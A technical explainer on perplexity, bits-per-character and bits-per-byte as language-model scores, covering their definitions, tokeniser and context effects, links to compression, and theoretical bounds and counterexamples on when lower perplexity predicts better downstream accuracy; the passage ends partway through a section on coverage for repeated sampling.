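# Perplexity and bits-per-character: what they measure and when they predict a language model's performance

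## What perplexity and bits-per-character measure

Perplexity and bits-per-character are scores for language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to text. Both are calculated from the probability a model gives to a passage that was not in its training data. The higher that probability, the lower (and better) both scores. They are called intrinsic measures because computing them requires only the model's own probabilities, without questions, an answer key or a human judge. A downstream task is any use or test of a model other than predicting text, such as answering exam questions, writing code or transcribing speech.

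Developers care mostly about downstream tasks but spend much of their time watching intrinsic scores, assuming that the two improve together. Sometimes they do, closely, and sometimes they don't, depending a good deal on what differed between the models being compared. The definitions come first because a reported perplexity also reflects several choices unrelated to how good the model is.

### Loss, perplexity and bits

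A language model works on tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word or a single character, and a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. To get the probability of a whole text $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next:

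$$p(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Any distribution over sequences factors this way, so a program that only predicts the next token also assigns a probability to every text.

The product is tiny for any text of useful length. A thousand tokens at a probability of one tenth each come to $10^{-1000}$. So researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and divide by the number of tokens. The result is the loss, also called the cross-entropy:

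$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The loss $L$ is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, with $L$ in nats. If a model always spreads its probability evenly over $k$ tokens, including the correct one, its perplexity is $k$. A perplexity of 16 therefore means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. An untrained model that gives equal probability to all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary has a perplexity of 50,000 and a loss of 10.8 nats. A model that always put all its probability on the correct token would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

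Perplexity is calculated from the average log probability a model assigns to the tokens that occur, so a perplexity of 16 doesn't mean the model has a one-in-sixteen chance of guessing the next token. For example, if there are two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the model predicts exactly those probabilities, its perplexity is 1.38. The reciprocal is 0.72, but always guessing the likelier option would be right nine times in ten. Because perplexity averages logarithms, a confident mistake raises it far more than a hesitant one. Assigning probability zero to a single token that occurs makes the loss infinite, while a single wrong guess lowers an accuracy score by only one item.

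The idea of an "equivalent choice" comes from speech recognition. Jelinek and colleagues introduced perplexity in 1977, in *Perplexity—a measure of the difficulty of speech recognition tasks*, because existing measures of a task's difficulty were misleading. These included vocabulary size and branching factor, the number of words that a task's grammar allows next. In their figures, the IBM-Raleigh task had a vocabulary of 250 words and a branching factor of 7.32, while CMU-AIX05 had 1,011 words and a branching factor of 35. By these measures CMU-AIX05 looks four or five times as hard, but its perplexity per word was 6.41, against 7.74 for IBM-Raleigh, so it was slightly easier. Perplexity was originally used to measure the difficulty of a task. Researchers later used it to compare language models by holding the text fixed and varying the model.

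Bits-per-character uses the same total with a different denominator. Instead of dividing by the number of tokens, one divides by the number of characters $T$ in the original text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, write it as

$$\text{BPC} = \frac{-\log_2 p(x_1, \dots, x_N)}{T}$$

Bits-per-byte divides by the number of bytes $B$, usually in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte in UTF-8, a Cyrillic letter two and a Hindi character three, so the two scores nearly coincide for English and differ by a factor of about two for Russian. All these quantities follow from the loss once one knows how many tokens, characters and bytes the text contains:

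| Quantity | Formula from the loss $L$ (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Perplexity per token | $e^{L}$ |
| Bits per token | $L / \ln 2$ |
| Bits-per-character | $(N/T) \cdot L / \ln 2$ |
| Bits-per-byte | $(N/B) \cdot L / \ln 2$ |

*Byte Language Models* (2026) applies the conversion in the last line to a validation corpus, the held-out text used to compute the loss. The corpus contains 18,523 documents, including books, web pages, Reddit posts and source code.

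Perplexity grows exponentially with bits, so the same improvement looks larger as a percentage of perplexity than as a percentage of bits. *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling*, an explainer in the online magazine The Gradient, gives a conversion that the researcher Alex Graves used for a corpus with 5.6 characters per word: perplexity per word equals $2^{5.6 \times \text{BPC}}$, where BPC is bits per character. Lowering BPC by 10%, from 1.0 to 0.9, lowers word perplexity by 32%, from 48.5 to 32.9.

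### The part of the loss that no model can remove

A perfect language model would still have a loss above zero, because text is not fully predictable. Write $P$ for the true distribution of the text and $Q$ for the model. The expected loss splits in two:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P[-\log Q]}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P[-\log P]}_{\text{entropy of the text}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log \tfrac{P}{Q}\right]}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

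Entropy is the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of extra bits that result from predicting with $Q$ instead of $P$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q$ and $P$ are the same. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.75, its loss is 0.415 bits when the coin lands heads and 2 bits when it lands tails, which averages 1.21 bits. The extra 0.21 bits is the model's KL divergence from the true distribution.

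Training can only shrink the second term. Nobody knows the true distribution of English, so nobody can tell how much of a 2-nat loss comes from that term. But we can compare two models on the same text. The entropy is the same for both, so it cancels, and on a large enough sample the difference between their losses is the difference between their KL divergences from the true distribution. The entropy doesn't generally cancel when the texts differ. A model with a higher perplexity on poems than on encyclopedia articles may be no worse at modeling poems, because the poems may just have more entropy.

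In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English at roughly 1 bit per character by having people guess the next letter of a text. Any language model's cross-entropy on English gives an upper bound on this entropy, since cross-entropy cannot be less than entropy. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM (1992) trained a model on 583 million words to predict each word from the previous two. It scored 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus, nearly six million characters from 500 documents printed in 1961. The researchers stressed that the bound holds only if whoever builds the model makes no use of the test text, a condition that is easy to break. A model that gives that one text a probability of 1 scores zero bits, which is not a valid bound for English. Even limiting the model to characters that occur in the sample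 would have lowered their figure.

Modern models reach values near Shannon's. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a figure consistent with his 1 bit per character. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) scored four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with varying amounts of preceding text. With 100 characters of context, the results were within Shannon's bounds. On web text they kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, so 1 bit should not be taken as the minimum. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. They may all be close to the true distribution, but all four are Transformers (the standard architecture), and models with a common design and similar training data could also share the same shortcomings. Poems needed more bits per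 character than web pages or Wikipedia, and their results did seem to level off. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether this is due to the nature of poetry or to how little of it was in the training data.

A bits-per-character figure always depends on how much context the model is given, and no one knows how far any current score is from the best possible one.

### The same number as a file size

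The "bits" in bits-per-character are literal. A language model combined with arithmetic coding makes a lossless compressor, and the size of the compressed file in bits is the model's total negative log-probability for the text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) describes the procedure.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. It divides this into one piece for each possible first symbol, each as wide as the probability the model gives that symbol, and keeps the piece for the symbol that actually occurs. It then divides that piece in proportion to the model's probabilities for the second symbol, and repeats this to the end of the text. In the paper's example, the string "AIXI", the model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. The model then gives "I" a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to between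 0.09 and 0.36. Its width is now 0.27, the product of 0.45 and 0.6. At the end, the width of the interval equals the probability of the whole text. Any number inside the interval identifies the text, and writing down such a number takes about $-\log_2$ of the width in binary digits, so more probable texts have shorter codes.

The decoder runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and finds which piece contains the number at each step. Rounding adds at most two bits for the entire text. A text of a million characters at 0.8 bits per character becomes a file of 100,000 bytes.

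This lets people compare the score with ordinary compression software. On the Brown Corpus, where plain storage takes 8 bits per character, Brown and colleagues reported 4.43 for the standard Unix compression command and 1.75 for their word model. On enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, Delétang and colleagues found that gzip reduced the text to 32.3% of its size and the stronger LZMA2 to 23.0%. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, reached 8.3%, or 0.66 bits per byte. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, which biases that figure in its favor. But it also had to compress the text in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes, a restriction that worsened gzip's result from 32.3% to 48.1%.

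The usual score also leaves out the size of the model, which the recipient needs to decompress the file. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so counting the model makes the compressed version of the one-gigabyte text about 140 times the size of the original. Evaluators leave the model out on the grounds that it can compress any amount of text, so its size per document shrinks towards zero. This omission is harmless only when the text is new to the model, because a model large enough to store the test text could score close to zero bits on it. Either counting the parameters or using unseen text would reveal this memorization, and in practice evaluators use unseen text.

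Language models are still a niche choice for compressing files. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) measured compression ratios above 7 on natural language (less than 1.15 bits per byte) and 11.2 on source code, where the standard tool zstd reached 3.06. The models were several orders of magnitude slower than zstd. Their speed hardly matters for evaluation, because adding up the log-probabilities gives the size of the compressed file without having to write it.

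### One sentence under two tokenisers

Suppose a sentence has 40 characters, and two models each give it a probability of $2^{-32}$, so each would compress it to 32 bits. The first model's tokeniser splits the sentence into 8 tokens, and the second's splits it into 10.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 32 bits | 32 bits |
| Tokens | 8 | 10 |
| Bits per token | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Loss (nats per token) | 2.77 | 2.22 |
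| Perplexity | 16 | 9.2 |
| Bits-per-character | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two models predict this sentence equally well, but model B has a much lower perplexity. Perplexity measures the average difficulty of one prediction, and model B makes more predictions, each of them easier. Perplexity equals 2 raised to the product of bits-per-character and characters per token, which gives $2^{0.8 \times 5}$ for the other model and $2^{0.8 \times 4}$ for model B. Perplexity is therefore biased against tokenisers with longer tokens, which *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes as those "that produce shorter sequences".

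Dividing by characters or bytes removes this distortion because those counts belong to the text. Brown and colleagues already gave it as a reason for scoring by the character in 1992: research groups would no longer need to agree on a vocabulary. Many recent papers go further and call bits-per-byte independent of the tokeniser. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this is too strong. They take untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ the same probability. Such a model costs $\log_2 V$ bits per token, so

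$$\text{bits-per-byte} = \text{tokens per byte} \times \log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, but the two changes do not cancel out. With byte-pair encoding (a common method that builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of symbols), the product is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. Two models that use different published English tokenisers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

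This is because the tokeniser is itself built from data. Frequent strings have become single tokens, so even a uniform guess over the vocabulary gives ordinary text a higher probability than gibberish of the same length. A tokeniser that chops text into blocks of $k$ bytes doesn't have this advantage. It has $256^k$ possible tokens and $1/k$ tokens per byte, so a uniform guess gives exactly 8 bits per byte for any $k$.

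Does this undermine the score? In Schaeffer and Koyejo's analysis it narrows what the score is about.

It has been proved that no measure can have three desirable properties at once: giving its best score only to the true distribution, giving equal scores to equal predictions, and giving equal scores to all untrained models. Bits-per-byte has only the first two. Two systems that assign the same probability as each other to every text always get the same score, as models A and B do, and in that sense bits-per-byte allows comparison across tokenisers. It scores the tokeniser and model together, so a difference between two pairs may come from the tokenisers, the models, or both.

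A text can usually be split into tokens in more than one way. "Bedrock", for example, might be one token or two. Strictly, the probability of the text is the sum over all possible splits, which is impractical to compute for all but very short texts. Brown and colleagues used only the split that their tokeniser produced, and evaluators today do the same. This can make the model's score look worse than it is, but never better, and the difference was slight for the IBM model.

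### What has to match before two scores are comparable

Both measures depend on the text being scored, including its punctuation. Raschka warns in an explainer on perplexity that a low value on news articles does not guarantee one on source code or medical text. Values from different corpora are not directly comparable because each includes the entropy of the text itself. The scores also depend on how the text is cleaned up beforehand. Shannon used only 26 letters and the space, while Brown and colleagues predicted all 95 printable characters. Of their 1.75 bits per character, 0.04 came from capital letters and 0.02 from spacing. Lower-casing the corpus first removes that 0.04 without improving the model.

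In older systems with word vocabularies, rare words offered an even easier way to lower perplexity. These systems usually replaced every word outside the vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. The model then had to predict only that some unlisted word came next, not which one, so a smaller vocabulary could yield a lower perplexity. The IBM model avoided this by counting the bits needed to spell unknown words, which made up all of the 0.08 bits it attributed to spelling. Current tokenisers can build any string from smaller pieces, so the problem has largely gone, but it affects many perplexities published before about 2018.

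Perplexity also depends on context. A model predicts better with more preceding text, so a longer context window (the number of tokens it can take in at once) is an advantage on long documents. Splitting the text differently can also change the same model's score. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* compares two methods using GPT-2 large, a 2019 OpenAI model with a 1,024-token window, and the test set of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The perplexity is 19.44 when the text is cut into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, where the first token of each block has no context and the next few have hardly any. With a sliding window that advances 512 tokens at a time and scores only the new ones, nearly every token has at least 512 tokens before it, and the perplexity improves by 15%, to 16.44.

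Huang and colleagues handled this by giving every model the same sliding window of 1,900 tokens. The match is still not exact, because 1,900 tokens cover more characters under one tokeniser than under another. They also chose this limit because the inputs in their downstream tests never exceeded 2,048 tokens. A longer window would have given models credit for using longer contexts, which those tests did not require.

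If a document is longer than the context window and the evaluator scores only the part that fits, dividing by the length of the whole document makes the result too low. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenisers, therefore scales the byte count of a truncated document down to the fraction it scored.

How sentence endings are counted can matter more than any of this. A model of sentences has to predict where each sentence stops. Otherwise the probabilities of all one-word sentences add up to 1, those of all two-word sentences also add up to 1, and the total over all lengths has no limit. Google's *Measuring Perplexity, Out-of-Vocabulary Rate, and N-gram Hit-Ratios* (2013) therefore counts four predictions for "I like bench-marking", one for each word and one for the end marker. Other conventions leave the marker out of the count. SRILM, a long-established toolkit for word-based language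 models, prints both versions. In results that a user posted to the SRILM User List (*Calculate perplexity*), one file has a perplexity of 1,744.69 with end markers in the denominator and 16,773.8 without. The total log-probability is the same, but it is divided by 80,189 predictions in the first case and 61,532 in the second. The gap is extreme because the file averages fewer than four words per sentence. For sentences of 20 words, a perplexity of 100 by the first convention would be about 126 by the second. That difference is still larger than many that papers report as progress, yet switching conventions does not change the errors a speech recogniser makes.

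Finally, the models should be of the same kind. Most chatbots start as base models, trained only to predict text, which developers then tune to follow instructions. Tuning shifts the model's probabilities towards question-and-answer exchanges and away from text in general, so its perplexity on web pages can rise without the model becoming less capable. Huang and colleagues restricted their comparison to base models for this reason.

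### Why masked models have no ordinary perplexity

Everything above depends on the chain rule, in which each token is predicted from the ones before it. BERT, a 2018 Google model that many search and classification systems have used, is instead trained to fill in blanked-out words using the words on both sides. Blanking out each word in turn and multiplying the resulting probabilities does not give the probability of the text.

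Predicting each word from all the others and multiplying the probabilities counts the information that words share more than once. If two coins always land the same way, the only possible outcomes are two heads and two tails, each with probability one half. Each coin determines the other, so the correct prediction for either one, given the other, has probability 1. The product is then 1 for two heads and 1 for two tails, so the "probabilities" of the possible outcomes add up to 2, and the one bit of real uncertainty is left out. The double counting is less complete in ordinary text, but it occurs whenever neighbouring words help to predict each other. Scores built this way can be useful for ranking sentences, but they are not code lengths, the entropy floor does not apply to them, and comparing them with GPT-2's perplexity is meaningless.

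### Why the measures persist

When Brown and colleagues proposed the Brown Corpus as a common test, they wrote that for speech recognition, translation and several other tasks, models with lower cross-entropy "lead directly to better performance". They reported no experiment in the paper to support this claim, and much of the later evidence complicates it, but researchers have continued to use the measures.

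One advantage of these measures is that they take little computation. Scoring a passage takes a single pass of the model for each window of text, with no need to generate an answer token by token. During training, the score takes almost no extra computation, because the loss on training text is what training minimises, and checking it on held-out text means running the same calculation on different data. Scoring also needs little text. Marin, an open project for building language models, compares two models on the same documents by mapping each one's token losses back onto bytes. According to Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the software by default reads at most 256 documents per dataset and 32 kilobytes per document, or about 8 megabytes per dataset.

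Those 8 megabytes contain about two million tokens, and each provides a measurement on a continuous scale. GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 test questions, each marked right or wrong. An improvement that shifts many probabilities slightly may clearly lower the loss but change very few of those marks. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the loss has a smaller advantage than the raw counts imply, but the advantage is still large.

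A perplexity test also needs no labels. An exam needs someone to write questions and check answers, and once it is public, its contents tend to leak into training data. A perplexity test can use any new text. Huang and colleagues collected 131 million characters of web pages, 98 million of code and 101 million of mathematics papers, all from the months just before their study, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. Evaluators can collect new text again once models may have trained on the old text. Some of the new text may still be familiar to a model, since new web pages often copy old ones. Marin's guide tells users to check where a passage came from before they treat a surprising score as evidence of ability.

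### Two things a model can approximate

Every language model approximates the distribution of text. Its loss is the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence, which measures the error in that approximation. The entropy is unknown but the same for every model, so we can use the loss to rank models without knowing how far any of them is from the true distribution.

"Approximate model" can also mean, more narrowly, a model that takes fewer resources to run and stands in for a larger one. It may be a compressed copy, with weights stored at lower precision or partly removed, or a small draft model that proposes tokens for a large one to check. The larger model's probabilities are available for every token at every position, so one can compute the KL divergence between the two models' predictions directly, without needing to know the unknown entropy of the text. Engineers nevertheless often judge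 compressed models by their perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how closely a model's predictions fit the text and only indirectly how closely they match the original model's. A stand-in could in principle have exactly the same perplexity as the larger model even though its predictions differ at many positions, if it gives some of the actual next tokens more probability than the larger model does and others correspondingly less.

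## Theory: what a low score guarantees and what it does not

A low enough loss guarantees accurate predictions. When a model's top choice for the next token is wrong, the correct token has a probability of at most one half, because the top choice has at least as much. The loss on that token is therefore at least 1 bit, so the share of wrong top choices cannot exceed the average loss in bits per token. With a loss of 0.05 bits per token, at most 5% of the top choices are wrong.

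This guarantee is usually uninformative for ordinary text, where losses tend to be above 1 bit per token, because it then limits the error rate only to some value above 100%. Much of that loss is the entropy of the text, which no model can remove. A more useful bound excludes the entropy and limits how many more errors the model makes than a perfect predictor, which also makes some.

### How divergence limits errors

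Consider a program that sees an input and has to choose one of several classes, such as the possible words in a recording or the possible answers to a question. A predictor that knew the true probabilities would always choose the most probable class. Statisticians call its error rate the Bayes error, $E_*$, and no other predictor can have a lower one. A model that only approximates the true probabilities has some error rate $E_q$, and its excess error is $\Delta = E_q - E_*$. In 2013 Nussbaum-Thom, Schlüter and colleagues derived a bound that connects this excess to the KL divergence of the model $Q$ from the true distribution $P$, in nats:

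$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) \;\ge\; g(\Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1+\Delta)\ln(1+\Delta) + (1-\Delta)\ln(1-\Delta)\big]$$

For small $\Delta$ the right-hand side is about $\Delta^2/2$, so the excess error is at most about $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows up to 20 percentage points of excess error, and halving that limit requires a divergence four times smaller. Above 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2), the bound allows any error rate.

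Nobody can improve this bound without further assumptions, even though it looks weak. *Refined Statistical Bounds for Classification Error Mismatches with Constrained Bayes Error* (Yang, Eminyan and colleagues, 2024) gives a case in which the bound is exact. Suppose two classes have true probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the model gives them 49.9% and 50.1%. The divergence is only about 0.02 nats, but the model always picks the less probable class, so its error rate is 60% instead of 40%.

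In this example even a perfect predictor is wrong 40% of the time. Many practical tasks are much less ambiguous. People transcribing speech get fewer than 1% of the words wrong under a wide range of conditions, so the Bayes error must be lower still. If it is at most $t$, with $t$ below one half, Yang and colleagues prove a stronger bound, which holds for $\Delta$ below $1-2t$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) \;\ge\; (\Delta + 2t)\; g\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\Delta + 2t}\right)$$

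When $t$ is 1%, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows about 5 percentage points of excess error instead of 20. The same group, at RWTH Aachen University, simulated pairs of distributions with 7 classes and 15 possible inputs. Some pairs fell on the curve along its whole length, so this bound too cannot be tightened.

The group's next paper brings the result closer to language models. In *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning* (2025), the researchers first replace the curve with a straight line that lies just below it:

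$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) \;\ge\; \ln(2-2t)\,\Delta + \beta, \qquad \beta = t\,\big[\ln(1-t) + \ln t + 2\ln 2\big]$$

The entropy and the Bayes error are fixed for a given task, so the upper bound on the model's error rate falls linearly as cross-entropy falls. With $t$ at 1%, each 0.01-nat reduction in cross-entropy lowers the bound by about 1.5 percentage points. The line fits the curve well at that value of $t$, but with $t$ at 8% it fits poorly when the excess error is small.

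Yang and colleagues then extend the bound to sequences, using speech recognition as the example. Speech recognition is usually scored by word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Computing it requires aligning two transcripts that may differ in length, so they assume equal lengths and count the positions where the words differ, which gives a figure no lower than the word error rate. They also assume a perfect acoustic model (the component that scores how well the sounds match each word), so that any errors come from the language model. Under these assumptions, the logarithm of the language model's perplexity sets an upper limit on the word error rate.

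This ceiling is much looser than it sounds, because the inequality uses the total cross-entropy for the whole sentence, whereas perplexity is calculated from the average per word. For a 20-word sentence, the bound excludes nothing unless the total divergence is under 0.69 nats, or about 0.035 nats per word, which means the model's perplexity must be within 3.5% of the lowest possible value. The ceiling also doesn't establish a correlation, since two recognisers can both stay below their ceilings while the one with the worse perplexity makes fewer errors. Speech researchers have observed word error rate rising and falling with perplexity in a regular way, but Yang and colleagues say that explaining this would require further upper and lower bounds.

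Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, give a similar guarantee for classifying whole texts. They start from the idea that many such tasks amount to completing a sentence. For example, to find out whether a film review is favourable, one can add "This movie is" to the end and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word. They call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it with little error, where no weight is larger than a limit $B$. They prove that if a model's cross-entropy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, a linear classifier on the model's outputs can solve natural tasks with an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The square root arises because, if the divergence between two sets of probabilities is $\varepsilon$, the absolute differences between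 them add up to at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so the weighted sum can change by at most $B\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.

However, $\varepsilon$ is an average over the whole corpus. If film reviews make up 1% of it, the divergence on reviews could be 100 times $\varepsilon$, and the possible error ten times as large. Saunshi and colleagues also leave aside the effects of architecture and training method, although models with equal loss can transfer differently to downstream tasks.

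### How the less accurate model can win

All of these results limit how bad a model with a low loss can be, but developers usually want to know whether the model with the lower loss is the better of two. There is no guarantee that it is, as an example with only ten predictions can show.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct token | 0.9 nine times, 0.001 once | 0.6 eight times, 0.3 twice |
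| Top choice correct | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Total loss (nats) | 7.86 | 6.49 |
| Perplexity | 2.19 | 1.91 |

In the two cases where model B gives the correct token a probability of 0.3, another token has a higher probability, so B's top choice is wrong. Model A is right more often but has the higher perplexity, because a single token accounts for 6.91 nats of its total loss of 7.86. Raising that token's probability from 0.001 to 0.004 would give A a slightly lower perplexity than B, but A's top choice there would still be wrong.

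Model A can have a high perplexity without being overconfident in its top choices. If it gives each of the ten a probability of 0.9, the expected number of correct answers is nine. Its perplexity is high because, in the one case it got wrong, it gave the correct token almost none of the remaining 0.1. This doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on the token a model ranks first.

Perplexity and accuracy can also diverge on multiple-choice tests, where evaluators often take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) points out that this answer depends only on how the options rank, while perplexity depends on the size of the probabilities. If a change to the model halves the probability of every option, the answers stay the same but perplexity on the correct ones rises. A smaller change that swaps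 the top two options could turn a right answer into a wrong one while barely affecting perplexity.

### Confidence against accuracy

How much more accurate does a model have to be to make up for higher confidence? Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work this out for a simple case. The model answers questions with two possible answers, always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$, and is right in a fraction $a$ of cases. Its log-perplexity (the same quantity as the loss) is then

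$$L = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

If its confidence changes to $c'$, setting the old and new log-perplexities equal gives the accuracy $a'$ at which the two models tie:

$$a' = \frac{L + \ln(1-c')}{\ln(1-c') - \ln c'}$$

Plotting $a'$ against confidence produces what the researchers call an iso-perplexity curve, along which perplexity stays constant. Take a model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.6. The formula gives these points on its curve:

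| Confidence | Accuracy with the same perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70.0% |
| 0.7 | 67.5% |
| 0.8 | 70.5% |
| 0.9 | 76.0% |
| 0.99 | 86.5% |
| 0.999 | 90.9% |

A model with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 75% is better at the task than the original but has a higher perplexity, so someone choosing by perplexity would reject it. As confidence increases, the accuracy needed to match the original's perplexity first falls, then rises toward 100% as confidence approaches 1. Raising confidence from 0.6 to 0.7 lets accuracy fall to 67.5% without increasing perplexity, because the original model's confidence was lower than its accuracy.

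For a fixed accuracy, perplexity is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, which is called calibration. If both models in this simple setting are calibrated and do better than chance, the more accurate one always has the lower perplexity, so the reversals here come from poor calibration. Developers can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy by adjusting its temperature, which sharpens or flattens all the probabilities but keeps their order. Speech researchers have tested a range of temperatures inside a recogniser.

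Even among calibrated models, the one with lower perplexity can be less accurate if confidence varies from question to question. Suppose every question has two possible answers. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 100% on half the questions, and 50% on the rest, is calibrated, with an accuracy of 75% and a perplexity of 1.41. Another calibrated model, which gives its chosen answer a probability of 76% every time and is right 76% of the time, is slightly more accurate but has a perplexity of 1.74. Many users would rather have the first model, because half its answers are certain and correct, so it isn't obvious that ranking by perplexity is wrong here.

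### A wrong copy at almost no cost

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a model can fail to copy some strings of bits exactly even though its log-perplexity on those strings is close to zero.

The proof relies on a theorem by Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most current chatbots, in which each token can draw only on those before it. It also requires the numbers that encode a token's position to stay within a bounded range however long the input is, which is true of most encodings in common use. For any such model and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a fraction $\delta$ such that if two inputs of equal length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of their tokens, the model's output probabilities for them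 differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Since $\delta$ depends on the model but not on the length of the input, changing one token other than the last in a sufficiently long input has almost no effect on these probabilities.

Suppose a model correctly copies every prefix of an infinite bit string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is below one half. If we flip one of the first $N$ bits, and $N$ is large enough, the flip changes less than a fraction $\delta$ of them, so the model's probabilities hardly change. The model still outputs the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The log-perplexity of the altered string is the average loss over its $N$ bits, and the loss on every other bit is almost as low as before. The loss on the flipped bit may be very large, but it is finite as long as the software keeps probabilities above some minimum, and averaging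 divides it by $N$. For long enough strings, the log-perplexity is therefore at most $-\ln(1-\gamma)$ plus an arbitrarily small amount. If the model is certain of every bit it copies, the log-perplexity approaches zero.

Suppose a model copying a 10,000-bit string is correctly certain of 9,999 bits and gives the true value of the remaining bit a probability of one in a million. Its log-perplexity is 0.0014 nats and its perplexity is 1.0014, but the copy is wrong.

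The researchers tested the effect on a small Transformer trained only to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google with about 4 billion parameters. They compared strings of zeros with strings of zeros ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the log-perplexities of the two converged, and the probability of a correct copy collapsed for the string ending in a one. The results for Gemma were noisy because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early. In a related test, Pasten and colleagues asked several language models to continue a sequence of 190 zeros, then 100 versions of it with one symbol changed at random. None of the models changed its next token for any version.

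The theorem proves that such inputs exist but gives no practical estimate of how long they must be or how often they occur. It assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token, and that it can copy one string confidently at any length, which is a strong assumption for real systems. The theorem might also not apply to other designs. Pasten and colleagues found that scaling attention (the mechanism by which a Transformer combines information from different tokens) with the logarithm of the input's length made models markedly more sensitive to small changes. The failure comes mostly from averaging, as Veličković and colleagues acknowledge, and a score computed only on the few tokens that matter would not dilute the mistake in the same way. Dilution remains a practical concern for long documents, because a model can miss the one figure that a question depends on and still predict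 nearly all of the surrounding text well.

In their last experiment, they test how often perplexity picks the wrong model in practice. They trained a Transformer to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, a task called parity. Training used strings of up to 16 bits and ran for 5,000 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and tested the checkpoints on new strings. On strings of the same lengths as in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident. The experiment shows that perplexity can track accuracy closely on familiar inputs and still mislead when the inputs change. It doesn't show how common such reversals are elsewhere, because all the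 checkpoints come from one training run on a task that Transformers are known to handle badly at unfamiliar lengths.

### Coverage: what repeated sampling needs

One might also want a model to produce the correct token within several samples, not only as its top choice. In the example of ten predictions, suppose each model draws ten samples for every token and a checker picks out a correct one if it appears. Model B would find a correct token to which it gave a probability of 0.3 about 97% of the time, while Model A would find one to which it gave a probability of 0.001 about 1% of the time. Model B, which has the lower perplexity, is now the better choice.

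Developers use models this way on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In Best-of-$N$ sampling, the model produces $N$ complete responses and a scoring program keeps the best. If each response is either right or wrong, the success rate is pass@$N$, the chance that at least one of $N$ responses is right. Reinforcement learning also depends on sampling right responses, because it trains a model by rewarding its good responses and there is nothing to reward on a question if every sampled response is wrong.

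Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure suited to this use. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a complete response, $P$ the distribution of responses in the data and $Q$ the model. The coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim P}\left[\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

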